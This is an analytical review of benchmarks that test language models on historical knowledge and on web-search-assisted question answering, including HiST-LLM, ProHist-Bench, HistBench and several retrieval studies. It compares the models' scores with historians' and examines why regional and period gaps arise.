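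Peter Turchin, one of the researchers, was surprised at "just how bad these models were", according to PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert level global history knowledge*. *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, an announcement from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work, answers "not yet". But no historians took the test. The models fell short of an answer key that many specialists had compiled while consulting the literature, and a specialist in ancient Rome, answering from memory, might do no better than GPT-4 Turbo on the rituals of early Hawaii.

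### Why Europe did not come first

Training-data coverage alone does not explain the models' accuracy. If it did, they should have done best on Europe and on recent centuries, but they did not do best on either. Averaged over the seven models, balanced accuracy was highest for Latin America (42.1%) and lowest for sub-Saharan Africa (36.5%) and Oceania (35.5%). Europe came sixth of the eight regions, with 38.9%.

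The low scores for Africa and Oceania are consistent with thin training-data coverage. Europe's score is harder to explain, and Hauser and colleagues say only that it is somewhat surprising. Their European category oddly includes the Lena River valley in Siberia, on which models did badly, but only about 5% of the European questions concern it. Far more of them concern Latium, the region around Rome, on which models scored just 38.1%, compared with 43.5% on Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran.

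There must be far more text about Rome than about Susiana. But most of it is probably about emperors, wars and buildings, while Seshat records whether each society had, say, debt relief or checks on religious orthodoxy. Seshat's reliance on mostly English sources also reduces the differences in coverage between regions, because a question about Oceania can exist only if somebody has already written about the matter, usually in English. The researchers expect the test to get harder for places such as China, Japan and Latin America as they add scholarship in other languages.

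The results by period are more striking. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on societies between 8000 and 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those after 1500 CE. The average for all seven models fell from 45.1% to 35.7%. (The scores for the two millennia before 8000 BCE mean little, since they rest on 34 questions.)

The most likely reason is that one general fact can settle many questions about very early societies. One of the worked examples is whether a society of around 7500 BCE had written fiction. Anyone who knows that writing came thousands of years later can answer "absent" without having heard of the society. This is an easy inference that requires no detailed knowledge of the period.

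Recent societies offer fewer such shortcuts, and the correct label can be debatable. Another worked example is whether people could change occupation in the British Empire between 1850 and 1968. Seshat's label is "inferred present", although its note describes steady shifts between generations in every social class. A model that answered "present" would be marked wrong, though many historians would probably agree with its answer.

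These scores are all out of date. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, although PsyPost reported that the researchers hoped to do one, and the Stanford page still lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey from June, reports that nobody had systematically compared models trained to reason with ordinary ones on historical tasks. Today's models would very probably score higher, since they recall far more facts than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it is unclear how much better they would be at telling evidence from inference.

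### Four hundred questions on China's imperial examinations

ProHist-Bench, which Gao and colleagues released in April 2026, covers a single subject in great depth. For more than 1,300 years, Chinese dynasties chose officials through a system of competitive examinations. Six historians wrote 400 questions about that system, using 125 books, articles and collections of documents. The questions are of four kinds:

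- Terms (90 questions), such as explaining the audit of examination papers under the Qing dynasty.
- Facts (150), such as how the Ming dynasty punished cheats.
- Historical reasoning (120), such as how scholars have connected the examinations with the social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties.
- Examination essays (40), which the model writes as if it were a candidate of the time.

The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, an average of 27 per question. A definition is typically worth 2 points, a well-organised fact 3, and a conclusion argued from evidence 4. An invented source loses 5 points. The score is the total after penalties, as a percentage of the points available, and cannot go below zero. DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the 18 models tested, marked the answers. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with the historians' marks.

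About 20 history professors and doctoral students also answered questions, some from memory and some with books. The table compares their scores with those of six models.

| | Terms | Facts | Historical reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with books | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Historians without books | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
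| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 24.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 21.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The best models did slightly better than historians without books, mainly because they recalled more facts. Historians with books scored about twice as high as the best models. These figures are rough, since GPT-5.2 without thinking scored 21.9 on facts here but only 7.7 in the main results, presumably because the comparison used fewer questions.

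In the main results, the best models scored just under 30 and most scored below 20. Chinese models did well, as you would expect if their training corpora contain more Chinese text, although Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. Models also scored higher on the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties than on the Liao and Jin, which left fewer records. Thinking made little difference, raising GPT-5.2 from 11.1 to 14.1 but leaving DeepSeek-V3.2 almost unchanged, at 18.8 without it and 18.7 with it.

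On the essays, by contrast, Qwen3-Max averaged 87, and nearly all the models mastered the required structure, which opens with a fixed sequence of steps. Most failures came from breaking a rule. For example, a model lost 60 points if it used a character from certain emperors' names. As on the Matura, a high essay mark is better evidence of command of the form than of historical judgement.

### How much of the reasoning score is recall?

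Gao and colleagues conclude that models lack the skills of professional research, especially the ability to reconcile conflicting accounts. Their marking criteria cast some doubt on this conclusion, because about 59% of the criteria reward setting out facts and fewer than 7% reward reasoning from evidence.

Even the reasoning questions depend heavily on recall. In the question about the Tang and Song, an answer earns 5 points for stating that the Japanese historian Naitō Konan proposed in the early twentieth century that the examinations changed fundamentally between the two dynasties. A historian who had never read Naitō could give an excellent argument about those changes and still not earn those 5 points.

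The paper also reports results by type of criterion. Gemini 3 Pro met 27% of the criteria for reasoning from evidence and 26% of those for organising facts, while Qwen3 235B met 38% and 25%. Of the 18 models, 15 did better on reasoning from evidence than on organising facts. This is not the pattern we would expect from models that know the facts but can't reason about them, although the two sets of criteria may not be equally difficult.

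Models did worst at integrating scholars' viewpoints, where most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria. These low scores may reflect poor judgement, missing knowledge or both. The criteria reward knowing who has argued what, including in recent research, so a model that had never learned the debate would fail them even if it was good at weighing arguments.

The average score fell from 20.9 to 8.4 on questions that the historians had labelled hard. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that models cannot make deep inferences. But hard questions also draw on more sources, and the researchers don't report how much worse the historians did on them.

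### Better prompts helped more than retrieval

The researchers then tried four other prompts. The first told the model that it was a senior historian, and asked for exact dates, places and people and for any scholarly disagreements. The second asked it to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fourth supplied retrieved passages. These are the averages over all 18 models, excluding the essays:

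| Prompt | Terms | Facts | Historical reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Senior historian | 22 | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| What, why, when, where, how, who | 25 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Step by step | 22 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Retrieval | 19 | 24 | 18 | 20 |

Asking the models for dates, names and disagreements raised the reasoning score by about 9 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning had no effect on it. The models could evidently supply a good deal that they had left out of their first answers. Each reasoning question had an average of 36 criteria, so a short, sensible answer was bound to score badly.

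Retrieval gave the best result on questions of fact but the worst of the four new prompts on terms. Gao and colleagues attribute its disappointing average to a lack of good material on early Chinese history in the collections that retrieval systems search. They say the passages were often irrelevant or incomplete and distracted the models. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell when it was given more passages, from 27.4 with 10 to 25.5 with 100.

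This is believable, because the system gave the models only fragments of Chinese Wikipedia, while historians with books could consult specialist works. So the gap between 20 and 61 does not fairly compare how well models and historians use sources.

It isn't clear that the passages raised the average from 17 to 20. The retrieval prompt also described the model as a research assistant with a command of history, and a similar instruction had raised scores to 22 without any passages. A cleaner test would have used the same instructions with and without the passages.

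### When the historian supplies the sources

Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is much more favourable in his January 2025 post *The leading AI models are now good historians*. The post describes three pieces of work with models that are now old.

In the first, GPT-4o transcribed and translated a passage of sixteenth-century Italian handwriting from a world map by Urbano Monte. It made about half a dozen small errors, such as a masculine ending in place of a feminine one, but none appreciably changed the meaning of a word. It also suggested further reading, including a useful book that was new to Breen.

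The second was a page from a book of medical recipes written in Mexico in the 1770s. OpenAI's o1 got most of the text right but read "phisica" as "poética", which turned a doctor's refusal to give a physical explanation of an illness into a refusal to give a "poetic" one. Asked to analyse the page, o1 pointed out a detail Breen had overlooked, an object on the chest of a small painted figure, and suggested it was a heart or a medallion. Breen thinks it is a physician's medicine chest. The model also tentatively dated the page to the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, at least a couple of generations too early. Breen doesn't remark on this error, but it is the clearest case in the post of an inference from incomplete evidence.

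For the third, Breen gave o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet quotations from the philosopher William James about the statistician Francis Galton, and asked for new interpretations. Among other things, o1 suggested that James had defended the privacy of the mind against Galton's urge to measure and classify people. Breen found this uncomfortably close to the analysis in his own unfinished book, but he judged o1's boldest ideas to be well informed but predictable, like those a class of graduate students would propose.

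Willison (2025), in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, points out that Breen supplied the documents every time, whereas HiST-LLM tests what models can recall. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between their results. A model may read a document from a minor kingdom well without knowing whether that kingdom had public markets.

Breen's cases are weaker evidence than a benchmark, since one historian chose the documents and judged the results, knowing that a model had produced them. James and Galton are also famous, so o1 may have learned its interpretation from existing scholarship on them. Transcription and extraction are easier to score than interpretation. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 83 on the University of Basel's RISE benchmark for extracting authors, dates and other publication details from images of historical documents,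 which is useful but requires little historical judgement.

### Errors of detail or of judgement?

Most errors on ProHist-Bench appear to be errors of detail. Gao and colleagues read the answers and found models giving a good general definition but leaving out the name of a punishment or the date when a title changed. Some models mixed up the terms that different dynasties used for the same level of examination, similar to the trouble with periods that Trzoss and colleagues found on the Matura. The historians' scores roughly doubled with books, which also suggests that the difficulty is mostly one of detail, because books supply facts far more readily than judgement.

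However, good judgement depends partly on knowing details. A historian who doesn't know that a term changed its meaning between the Song and the Ming will misread a document that uses it, and the mistake will look like bad judgement. Similarly, when o1 dated the Mexican manuscript, it may have weighed the handwriting and costume badly, or it may never have learned enough about either.

None of these tests measures well whether a model can reach an original, well-supported conclusion. A model that correctly chooses "inferred present" in HiST-LLM shows some sense of how strong the evidence is, but the benchmark doesn't mark the model's reasoning. ProHist-Bench does mark arguments, but against a list of points that historians drew up beforehand, so an original and well-supported conclusion might get no marks. Breen's complaint that o1 was predictable comes closest to assessing originality, but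 it is one reader's opinion.

The obvious next experiment is to give the models the 125 works that the question-writers used. If the models then scored near 61, missing detail would account for most of their deficit, but if they stayed near 30, they would have a problem with using evidence. A tester could do the same on a small scale with the anonymous news from Lublin of March 1569, by supplying a transcription and other accounts of the sejm and asking whether the Podlasie envoys had really sold their support for food money. Historians could then mark the answers without knowing which came from a model.

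## Does searching the web make up for thin training coverage?

Search lets a model answer many questions it could not answer from memory. But places and periods with little training text often have few web pages too, and those pages can be hard to find. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models paragraphs from a keyword search, answers improved most on rare facts, but every answer in that test was in Wikipedia, which may not be true for a question about the Lublin court books.

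### The steps of a searched answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who scratched a note about the Union of Lublin into the wall of the castle chapel. To find Piotr Jeżewski's name by searching, the model must complete five steps, and thin training coverage can cause problems at each one.

1. Deciding to search. The model has to suspect that its memory isn't good enough. If it has mixed up Jeżewski with somebody better known, it may answer straight away.
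2. Wording the query. The best page is probably in Polish, and a model that has read little about the chapel may not know what Polish writers call it.
3. Finding a page. Somebody must have put the fact online, the website must let the search tool in, and the search engine must rank the page high enough for the model to see it.
4. Reading the page. The model has to pick out the right name, sometimes from only the few lines that a search engine displays.
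5. Weighing the page against memory and against other pages. The less a model knows about the subject, the harder it is to spot a bad source.

Losses at these steps multiply. Take some invented figures for a thinly covered country: 70% of the answers are online, the model finds the right page for 80% of those, and it reads 95% of the pages it finds correctly. Search then supplies this share of the answers:

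0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.53

Suppose the web contains the answers to 70% of questions about a thinly covered country, the model finds 80% of those answers, and it correctly reads 95% of what it finds. It would then answer 53% of the questions correctly. For a well-covered country, the three figures might be 98%, 95% and 95%, which gives 88%. The gap is 35 points even though the model reads pages about both countries equally well. Perfect reading would raise the first country's 53% only to 56%, and perfect finding would raise it to about 67%. Even with both, search could not get past 70%, because the other answers aren't on the web.

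The model can recall some of the missing 47%, but a smaller share than it recalls of all the answers, because the facts that are hardest to find online are usually also the ones with the least training text. For example, a model that can recall 40% of all the answers might recall only 10% of the missing ones. Memory would then add about 5 percentage points, compared with about 19 if the model could recall 40% of the missing answers too.

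### Do models search when they need to?

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested the first step on four models, most recently in August 2026. The main set of 783 questions is the better match for history because it asks about dated facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Each model answered once with search off and once with the option to search up to twice, though the prompt did not tell it to search.

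A second set of 288 questions covers things that changed after the models' training, such as who now holds an office. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Past facts, no search | Past facts, search on | Recent changes, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |

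Search cut GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini from 23 points to 6 on questions about past facts. So when the web covers a subject well, search can make up for most of what a smaller model hasn't stored.

The smaller models were also fairly good at selecting which questions to search. Haiku searched on 681 of the 783 questions. With search off, it had answered only 36% of those correctly, compared with about 80% of the questions on which it did not search. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 40% and 94%. On the 681 questions, searching corrected 295 of Haiku's 438 wrong answers and made 33 of its 243 right answers wrong.

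The equivalent counts for the two larger models cannot be right. For GPT-5, they include 418 questions that it got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% implies only about 192 wrong answers.

The models searched the web for 88% to 94% of the questions about recent changes and answered the rest incorrectly. Those unsearched questions account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of their errors. Two annotators reviewed samples of the searches that ended in a wrong answer. On past facts, 50% to 60% of these failures came from a badly worded query, 23% to 40% from a poor or outdated source, and 11% to 17% from misusing a good page.

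Kale also had a simple program look up each of the recent questions on Google and give the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%, well above the models' accuracy with their own searches. The program used a different search engine from the models' built-in tools, so better queries may not explain the whole gain. The result does show that the answers were easy to find. The test was designed so that a standard search should turn up each answer in its first one or two results, which would not be true of much of local history.

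The paper also concludes that models become overconfident once they can search. With search on, GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 17 points on average. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, GPT-5 could be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, so overconfidence cannot explain the whole difference.

### Is there a page to find?

The collections that models search also have gaps. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) draws on Spanish Wikipedia for questions about Latin America. Its material includes 1,306 articles on music but only 140 on crafts. The paper attributes this difference to editors' interests rather than the subjects' importance. (Models also did worst on crafts in the test on Poitou.) *CORAL* (2026) points out, about its own method,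 that a system that searches only Wikipedia must fail when Wikipedia lacks the answer, however well it searches.

The web has more pages than a model's training data, but search engines index some of them badly. *MSQA* (2026) gave several models results from the same web search and found that the gains were limited and varied from culture to culture. It attributes this to local sources that are hard to find and to models' failure to connect what they retrieved with the question. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) similarly found that retrieval helped in some languages on multiple-choice questions about everyday culture, but that results in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese still lagged.

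These tests cover customs and food as well as history. *CUS-QA* (2025) comes closer to testing knowledge of a single country's history. Native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian used Wikipedia in their own languages to write questions about history, politics, geography and culture that are well known in their countries but little known abroad. The best models answered just over 40% of the text questions correctly. Search should help a great deal, because each subject has a Wikipedia page, but the model would still have to search in the right language, since some of the pages exist only in that language.

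### Fact-checking in six regions

A direct way to find out whether retrieval narrows a regional gap is to give models the same questions with and without it. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, did this with 600 statements from news articles of 2017 to 2023. There were 100 statements from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. Three models had to label each statement true, false or unclear in three situations:

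- with only the statement;
- with a tool that fetched Wikipedia articles by name, which the model could use up to 15 times;
- with the news article or fact-check from which the statement came.

The researchers count North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the North and then the South.

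| Model | Statement only | Wikipedia tool | Article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 / 55 | 42 / 23 | 100 / 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 / 78 | 63 / 34 | 99 / 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 / 75 | 88 / 72 | 100 / 98 |

Giving the models the right article raised every score and almost closed the gap between North and South. With the article, the three models together got 5 of 900 answers wrong for the North and 17 of 900 for the South. The Wikipedia tool lowered the scores. It widened Sonnet's gap from 14 points to 29 and Llama's by about 3 points, and left GPT-4o's unchanged.

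The drop with Wikipedia looks worse than it is, because Coelho and colleagues count "unclear" as a wrong answer. GPT-4o labelled 184 statements unclear when it had only the statement, and 396 when it could consult Wikipedia. When it did choose true or false, it was right 94% of the time without Wikipedia and 97% of the time with it. Sonnet's figure was 92% in both cases. With access to Wikipedia, these two models chose true or false less often, but were right about as often when they did.

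That reluctance is often reasonable, because an encyclopedia seldom records that somebody did not say something. To check a statement about remarks Vladimir Putin supposedly made about rich Africans, GPT-4o looked in the article about Putin for a section on controversies, then for one on racism, and finally read the one on his public image. The study is therefore a weak test of full web search. It is much better evidence that the regional gap arises before the reading step, since the models could read articles from Africa almost as well as articles from Europe.

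### News in six languages

In a larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested full web search in six chatbots, each using its own search tools, from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on each of six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100. Each question was in the language of its article. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all six chatbots together and for three of them individually.

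| BBC service | All six | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US & Canada (English) | 91.3 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 88.6 |
| Turkish | 90.0 | 96.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 |
| Russian | 89.9 | 98.0 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| Arabic | 89.2 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| Afrique (French) | 88.9 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Hindi | 79.3 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.4 |

The options make these scores flattering. When the researchers put one day's questions without options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

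Five of the services score within 2.4 points of one another, so asking in a language other than English does not generally lower scores. The exception is Hindi, on which every chatbot did worst. The Hindi service carries more local stories, which are harder in every language, but that explains only part of the difference.

When the researchers switched search off, the models scored 51% to 61% on the American and Canadian questions, and search added 31 to 46 points. On the Hindi questions, search added as little as 15 points for GPT-5, which had scored about 60% without it. So GPT-5 did about equally well on both sets from memory and guesswork, and fell 13 points behind on the Hindi questions only when it could search.

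Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to models answering Hindi questions from English pages on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models gave the figure of 10% to 12% found in English maritime reports. For Hindi questions, models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, though it made up only 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, made up 2.2%. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, so the searches may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get.

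Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it had found a source on the right subject but with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3%. All three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in Kale's samples.

Access can also fail for legal reasons. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited one. A model may therefore be unable to open a page that any reader can see, and this could also happen with newspaper archives or publishers' websites.

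Search should be more reliable for famous historical events than for the day's news. Many pages give the same year for the Union of Lublin, for example, and a model can check them against what it learned in training. For little-known events, search is likely to be less reliable than for news. A BBC article is recent, well indexed and written as a web page, whereas the only source for a detail of local history may be a scanned book, an exhibition catalogue, or a manuscript that nobody has photographed.

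The Hindi errors are the most likely to recur in questions about national history, because they arise when local and English sources cover the same subject differently. A model asked in Polish when the sejm at Lublin ended might find an English page that gives only the date of the union, 1 July, and answer with that. The results for Turkish and Russian suggest that this would happen less often in Polish than in Hindi. Lithuanian is harder to predict, because it has far fewer speakers than any language in the study.

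### History questions with search switched on

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HistBench, the main test of search on historical research. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, helped build it. Its 414 questions draw on material in 29 languages, and many depend on a manuscript, photograph, map or inscription. One question is which papyrus a few lines of Greek come from, and another is how many vehicles and men the Chinese commander Duo You captured from the Xianyun.

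The researchers also built HistAgent, a program that gives GPT-4o tools to transcribe handwriting, translate, trace the sources of images, and search Google Books, Google Scholar and a publisher's collection of academic works. For comparison, they ran GPT-4o in Open Deep Research, a general-purpose program for browsing the web, and tested several models with ordinary web search. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on one attempt, grouped by the difficulty level the researchers had assigned.

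| System | Basic | Intermediate | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18.1 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| o4-mini | 28.9 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| HistAgent (GPT-4o) | 28.9 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| Open Deep Research (GPT-4o) | 16.3 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.9 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Grok 3 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

HistAgent's tools raised GPT-4o's score from 18.6% to 27.5%, or 37 more correct answers. Most of that gain must come from something other than more browsing, since Open Deep Research added less than 2 points. Qiu and colleagues say that HistAgent matches or beats o3, but that is true only if HistAgent gets two attempts (36.5%) and o3 gets one.

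Surprisingly, four of the seven systems scored at least 6 points lower on the basic questions than on either of the other difficulty levels, and o3 scored less than half as much on them as on the challenging ones. Research assistants wrote most of the basic questions, and many of these ask for a particular fact from a particular text. They take little reasoning, but a model that cannot find the text has little chance of answering them. HistAgent beat o3 by 11 points on the basic questions and lost to it on the other two levels, which is what one would expect if access to books and journals explained its lead.

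HistBench cannot show how much search helps, because every model in the comparison could search the web. Before the final review, the researchers discarded any question that more than two models could answer without the source material, so scores without search would probably be low. The models used for this screening were GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which puts those three at a disadvantage in the comparison.

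The ICML 2026 version, also called *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, revises HistAgent's score to 28.5% and leaves GPT-4o's at 18.6%. Its main comparisons are still with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, which are now old, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

In *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), which asks about videos from different cultures, search raised GPT-5's score only from 42.2 to 44.8. According to the paper, text search is little use to a model that has not recognised what it is looking at. The same problem probably limits search on HistBench, which has 96 questions based on pictures and 88 based on manuscripts. Gao and colleagues also found no clear benefit from retrieval on text-only questions about China's imperial examinations, though their system searched only Chinese Wikipedia.

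### Do models use what they find?

A model that can search the web may still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this using BrowseComp, an established test whose questions are supposed to need long and persistent browsing. Without any tools, six recent models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. A high score on such a test therefore partly reflects recall.

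The researchers then gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and the best model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. A model with a good memory should have done about as well as it did without search.

Bad judgement may not explain all of this large drop. Some of the documents left in the collection looked relevant but were misleading. A model that finds no support may also decline to answer, which the test would count as a failure even though a user might prefer it to a guess. Still, MiniMax evidently lost or withheld many answers it could have given without searching. The same could happen when someone asks who commanded in a little-known battle, if the model has the right name in memory but the search finds only pages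 about other battles.

More than half of the models' queries began from a name or idea that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a document they had found. Experts also search this way, though *LiveBrowseComp* treats it as a fault. A historian who suspects that the Lithuanian commander at Ula was a Radziwiłł will look for the Radziwiłłs first. But this method depends on knowledge that a model lacks when its training coverage is thin. A model that has never learned the battle's other name, Chashniki, will not start a search with it.

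To see how models search without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which is 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This supports the view that the models scored lower on the new questions because they could not rely on memory.

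Obscure history is much like these new questions, where search supplied nearly all of the score. On that evidence, search would help far more than memory with obscure history, but it would work less well than the results on established tests suggest.

Models also often failed to use good evidence. In the BrowseComp experiments, when a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four models the researchers traced used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Misreading was rare in the BBC study, but its task was very different. A BBC question usually needs one fact from one article, while a BrowseComp question may need a chain of clues, and a document that supports one link can look unimportant when the model first sees it. A multi-hop question about national history would be more like BrowseComp.

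Models sometimes answer from the short extracts, or snippets, that search engines show below each result, without opening the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that on questions about sport, 20.2% of the answers open models took from snippets alone were out of date (53 of 262), compared with 1 of 48 answers that cited a page the model had opened. The second group is small, and the models chose which pages to open. An outdated snippet matters less for a battle of 1564 than for a football club's manager, but a snippet can also show a date without showing what happened on it.

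Searching can make answers worse when it returns bad pages. For *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% correctly from memory and 11.0% when the prompt included search results. On the questions whose answers never change, which are the most similar to historical questions, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 21.5% to 17.7%.

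GPT-5's score, by contrast, rose from 37.8% to 63.8% over the whole set. GPT-5 could run its own searches, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was given search results. Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5 after the questions had become public, so contamination may have raised its score. Even so, the 26-point gain suggests that newer models are much better at dealing with unreliable pages.

Chatbots are worse at handling questions that contain a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their news questions, for instance by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added an "insufficient information" option. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst, failing to notice the false detail 64% of the time.

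People who ask about unfamiliar history often get a detail wrong. If someone asks how Jan Karol Chodkiewicz won the battle of Ula, the model has to find that a Radziwiłł commanded there, but the name in the question skews the search towards Chodkiewicz, and there is much more to find about him. It is safer to leave the name out and ask twice, once with search on and once with it off. If the answers differ, the user can open the cited page to check whether it is about the right battle.
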